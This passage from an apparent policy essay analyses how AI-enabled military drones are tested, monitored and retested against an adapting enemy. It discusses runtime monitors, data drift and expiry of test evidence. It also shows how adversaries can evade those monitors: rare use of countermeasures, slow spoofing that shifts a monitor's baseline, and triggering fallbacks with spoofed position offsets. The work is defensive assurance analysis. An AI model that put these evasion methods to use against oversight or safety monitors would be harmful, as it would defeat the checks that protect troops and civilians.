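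They also name two obstacles to borrowing the method from cars. Driving conditions are much easier to describe in advance than a contested battlefield, and military systems face an enemy who is trying to defeat them. Both obstacles apply to the drone, since a commander can check the weather before launch but may have no way to find out whether the enemy hung a net across the valley overnight.

Operating limits are easier to enforce when they are stated as effects on the drone rather than as specific threats. The drone can measure how long it has gone without a satellite fix, so the 12-minute limit works even against a jammer that nobody has modeled. A limit on nets works only if somebody sees the net. A test team is unlikely to have written any limit that would cover the ambush at the river bend.

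Operating limits also rule out missions, and a drone restricted to lightly jammed areas may be useless along most of a front. Examples in the Department of Defense guidebook suggest that the drone's own side may also push to use it beyond its limits. The GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was meant for fixed targets such as buildings, but crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The guidebook also describes a hypothetical surveillance aircraft designed for a minor conflict that commanders later need in a major war without GPS. Those commanders would know from an operating limit that the tests didn't cover the mission, but they might have no other aircraft to send.

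### Monitoring, fallback and expiry

The Department of Defense manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems already requires much of this cycle. Test strategies must identify the performance measures that testers will re-evaluate during service, partly because of the "rapidly changing threat environment." They must also include a plan to monitor changes in the system or its surroundings that may require more testing. The program manager must set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding.

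Test organizations must also make it possible to detect data drift in time. Data drift occurs when the data a system receives shifts away from the data its builders and testers used. If the drone's camera matches the ground to its stored images less often than it did in tests, for example, the data may have drifted.

The manual also requires test organizations to support monitoring of fielded systems. Its examples include automatic alerts, ways to disengage a system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode when the system performs poorly. In a safer mode, the drone might disarm and fly home using its motion sensors. The guidebook recommends runtime assurance, in which monitoring software detects a problem during operation and switches the system to a backup or recovery mode. It warns that defining the boundary of safe behavior and checking it in real time is a significant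 challenge.

The manual sets no deadline for detecting drift or finishing a retest, and no expiry date for old results, so each program sets its own pace. A program could have a plan for every step and still take a year to complete the cycle.

Richard and colleagues propose expiry conditions for test evidence and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. They describe how an agent's accumulated memory can change its behavior without a new software version, so nothing prompts a retest. Similarly, the drone's software can stay the same while the enemy changes. In both cases, the version on record remains approved while its test results become less relevant.

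Officials could set an expiry date for the drone's approval, using the earlier arrival model to decide how much risk of an outdated threat model they will accept. Approval could also expire after an event, such as the enemy capturing an intact drone. Results about physics, such as how a ridge weakens a radio signal, could have much later expiry dates than results about a jamming crew's habits.

An expiry date has little effect unless officials decide in advance what happens when it passes. Few commanders would ground a useful weapon during a battle because its certificate had lapsed. A more realistic rule might restrict the drone to targets far from friendly troops and civilians until new test results arrive.

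### How fast the retest has to be

Suppose a new countermeasure appears every 90 days and defeats the drone until a tested repair reaches the troops. Detecting the countermeasure takes 14 days and repairing the drone takes 10. A live retest takes another 60, because the team has to book a range and build a surrogate for the new threat. The drone is exposed for 14 + 10 + 60 = 84 days in every 90. If a 5-day simulated retest replaces the live one, the drone is exposed for 29 days.

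This calculation assumes that countermeasures arrive on a regular schedule and work everywhere at once, that the steps happen one after another, that every repair works, and that installing it takes no time. The 5 days have to include modeling the new countermeasure. If countermeasures arrive at random, 90 days apart on average, some periods of exposure overlap. If the team can also work on several repairs at once, the drone faces at least one unanswered countermeasure 61 percent of the time with live retests (1 − e^(−84/90)) and 28 percent with simulated ones.

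The benefit of simulation also depends on the enemy's pace. With a regular schedule, the drone is exposed for these shares of the time:

| New countermeasure every | Live retest | Simulated retest |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100% | 97% |
| 60 days | 100% | 48% |
| 90 days | 93% | 32% |
| 180 days | 47% | 16% |
| 365 days | 23% | 8% |

Fast simulation helps most when the enemy needs about 84 days to adapt, because live retests then always finish too late to protect the drone, while simulated ones leave it protected about two-thirds of the time. Simulation barely helps against an enemy that adapts in 30 days, and some estimates from Ukraine are as short as two weeks. Detection and repair take 24 of the 29 days in a response that uses simulation, so a program facing such an enemy would gain more by speeding them up. Cutting detection from 14 days to 4 would save twice as much time as eliminating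 the simulated retest.

When an enemy adapts, earlier simulation results lose value because they describe the enemy as it was before. A fast new simulation can become more useful, though, because the drone would otherwise spend most of its time waiting for a live retest. A program office could therefore reasonably ask for less credit for its old runs and more for its ability to produce new ones quickly.

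That argument holds only if somebody has observed the new countermeasure and modeled it correctly. Each day spent building and checking the model adds a day of exposure, and after 55 extra days the simulated retest is no faster than the live one. If the enemy has bought a stronger jammer, engineers may need to change only one number in the model. A jammer that uses AI to change its signal is much harder to model, and the Pentagon was still developing models of such threats in fiscal 2025, according to DOT&E.

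A simulated retest can tolerate some mistakes. If it approves a useless repair one time in five, and each mistake adds another 29 days, average exposure rises from 29 days to about 36, still well below 84. But this calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the threat model is wrong, the simulation may approve one useless repair after another.

Drone losses also don't have to continue for the whole period of exposure, because once troops detect the countermeasure on day 14, officials can tighten the operating limits to keep the drone away from it. The drone then flies unprotected only for those first 14 days, whichever kind of retest follows, so faster detection is mainly what reduces losses. During the wait for a retest, which is 70 days for a live one or 15 for a simulated one, the military gives up missions rather than drones. Faster retesting therefore mainly returns the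 drones to full use sooner.

Officials can also combine the two kinds of test. They could release a repair to a few units after the 5-day simulation, continue with live flights, and withdraw the repair if those flights go badly. They could also feed simulated threats to real equipment during a live test, so the team does not have to build a surrogate. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E recommended that the Pentagon improve its tools for doing this and its models of electronic warfare.

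### How far the proposals rely on simulation

None of these proposals would approve a weapon on simulation alone. Under the Department of Defense manual, simulation complements live data and is used for work that live tests do badly, such as exploring rare and dangerous conditions. Dynamic certification combines modeling with testing and human judgments about risk that can change over time. Richard and colleagues discuss simulation only briefly. For groups of AI agents working together, they cite a strategy that combines it with red-teaming, observation and benchmarks, because no single method reveals every kind of failure.

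*The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) makes the most detailed case for fast testing. Douglas Schmidt, who approved the manual, and Guertin are both former heads of DOT&E, and they wrote the paper with John Robert of the Software Engineering Institute. They argue that how well weapons perform increasingly depends on software. The Navy, for example, updated the Aegis combat system on its warships at sea in 2024. The three would run automated tests after every software change and put a new drone through thousands of virtual trials.

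They still conclude that, with current technology and budgets, simulation can't fully replace live trials, since even small modeling errors can make results look too good. The tools for automating realistic tests are also immature. They accept that no test fully anticipates "a wily opponent," so they want systems that engineers can change quickly when the enemy does something new. This position supports the reply, but it also concedes the objection's main point about prewar tests.

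*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, which might include shared models of enemy threats. If one office modeled a new jammer, every affected program could start its retest with that model, which would help keep the simulated retest near 5 days. But a mistake in the shared model would also spread to every program that used it. CNAS (2024) had earlier recommended that test plans explain how testers will validate simulations of places where an enemy is expected to jam or deceive the AI.

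Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects AI updates within hours or days. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he warned that AI goes stale without them because the enemy will counter it. He suggested that specially qualified people in combat units might do some of the testing during a war. This could remove much of the delay, but they would also need up-to-date threat models and time away from the fighting.

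### Threats that monitors miss

Detection in 14 days is an optimistic assumption for some countermeasures. Suppose a unit flies the drone five times a day and normally loses 5 percent of flights. Over 14 days, it would expect to lose 3.5 of 70 flights. If the enemy uses a new and fully effective countermeasure on a tenth of flights, expected losses rise to about ten, which the unit would probably notice. If the enemy uses it on only one flight in a hundred, expected losses rise to about 4.2, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. An enemy could therefore keep a countermeasure secret by using it rarely, and save it for an important day.

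Onboard monitors can also miss deception, such as slow spoofing. Some monitors update their baseline for normal behavior as new data comes in, and Richard and colleagues warn that a slow decline can shift this baseline until the decline counts as normal. They recommend pairing such monitors with a fixed reference. For the drone, engineers could keep an exact copy of the approved software, replay recent flights through it and compare its behavior with the test record. This would show whether the inputs had changed since approval, but only if the recordings contained some trace of the deception.

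Engineers often have no recording of the flights they most need to study. A jammed drone can't transmit its data, and engineers can't recover the memory of a drone that crashes behind enemy lines. If ten of the 70 flights end this way, the engineers have recordings of up to 60 successful flights and none of the ten failures, while the enemy has ten wrecks. The 14 days could then be enough to notice a problem but not to identify it.

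Some partial remedies exist. A second drone could watch from a distance, or the first could store a short record in a part that troops might recover. Engineers can also look for near misses among the flights that returned. If several drones briefly lost track of their position over the same wood, a jammer there may explain the ones that disappeared.

### Fallbacks that help the enemy

A fallback gives the enemy another way to stop a mission. Suppose the drone turns back whenever its satellite position and its camera position differ by more than 100 meters. This protects it from being steered off course by spoofing, but an enemy can now send it home with a cheap spoofer that creates a difference of 101 meters. If the drone always returns along the same route, the enemy can also wait there with shotguns.

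Other fallbacks have similar problems. A drone that hands control to a human pilot depends on a radio link that the enemy may be jamming. Returning to an earlier software version helps if the latest update is faulty, but it restores the weaknesses that the update fixed, and the enemy may already know how to exploit them.

The hazard analysis of an aircraft flown by a neural network, described earlier, found that the maneuver meant to return control safely to a person might itself be unsafe. People can also switch off a system that is working well. Josh Wallin, who wrote the 2025 CNAS report, told the magazine that many of the novel behaviors DARPA's dogfighting AI had shown in simulation led test pilots to switch it off in flight. The safety pilots never had to do so in the September 2023 dogfights, so Wallin may have meant other flights. Whichever flights he meant, a simulation without a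 cautious pilot would overstate how often the AI finishes a mission.

Testers should therefore reward a red team for triggering the fallback as well as for bringing down the drone. Designers can make the fallback less predictable, for example by varying the route home. Richard and colleagues advise protecting a monitor's thresholds so that an enemy can't learn them. That is difficult once the enemy has captured a drone, because enemy engineers can feed the drone false signals until it turns back.

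### Updates that break something else

Each repair can introduce a new fault. Suppose 5 percent of updates break some other function. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is then about 19 percent with an update every 90 days and about 74 percent with an update every two weeks. A program that updates often to keep up with an enemy that adapts quickly therefore needs better checks on each update than a program that updates rarely.

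Simulation suits these checks, known as regression tests, because most of the threats they cover already have validated models. After every change, engineers could run overnight simulated flights against all the old jammers and compare the results with the previous version's. Schmidt and Guertin recommend this, along with limited releases that units can quickly reverse.

Connections between systems are harder to check. Schmidt and Guertin describe an experiment with Project Overmatch, a Navy effort to link its forces. The developers delivered a new capability quickly over the air, but confirming that it worked with other systems on a large scale was complex and slow. If an update changes how the drone reports its position, a regression test of the drone alone may pass while the artillery unit that uses those reports receives wrong coordinates.

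### The first battle and harm that can't be undone

Before a war starts, a unit has no combat losses to monitor and no new enemy tactics to simulate. The cycle of monitoring and retesting begins only when the enemy acts, and that first action may be decisive. Ukraine's truck raid took 18 months to prepare, but the attack ended too quickly for Russia to detect the method, repair its defenses and retest them. An enemy that has saved a countermeasure for the first day of a war could similarly defeat every drone in the opening attack.

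Armies can learn something from wars fought by others, as the makers of the V-BAT did when they flew it in Ukraine. They can also commit a few drones first and keep different weapons in reserve, so that one countermeasure can't defeat everything at once. Even with both steps, officials still depend on a forecast of how the drone will perform on the first day of fighting.

The cycle also assumes that early failures are tolerable. This is reasonable for an unarmed scouting drone, whose failures usually mean lost money and information, but not for an armed drone that spoofing can lead to attack the wrong people. Suppose a new spoofing method causes one such attack in every 35 flights. At five flights a day, the unit should expect two in the 14 days. Officials could ground the drone after the first attack, but by then it would already have killed people.

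For failures like this, officials need safeguards that work before anyone has identified the new threat. Richard and colleagues suggest rules that software checks before it allows any high-consequence action. The software could block the drone from arming outside an approved area, but a spoofer might fake a position inside it. A timer that keeps the warhead unarmed for the first few minutes of flight doesn't depend on position signals, so it would protect the launch crew from a drone that turned back early, but it wouldn't protect civilians near the target.
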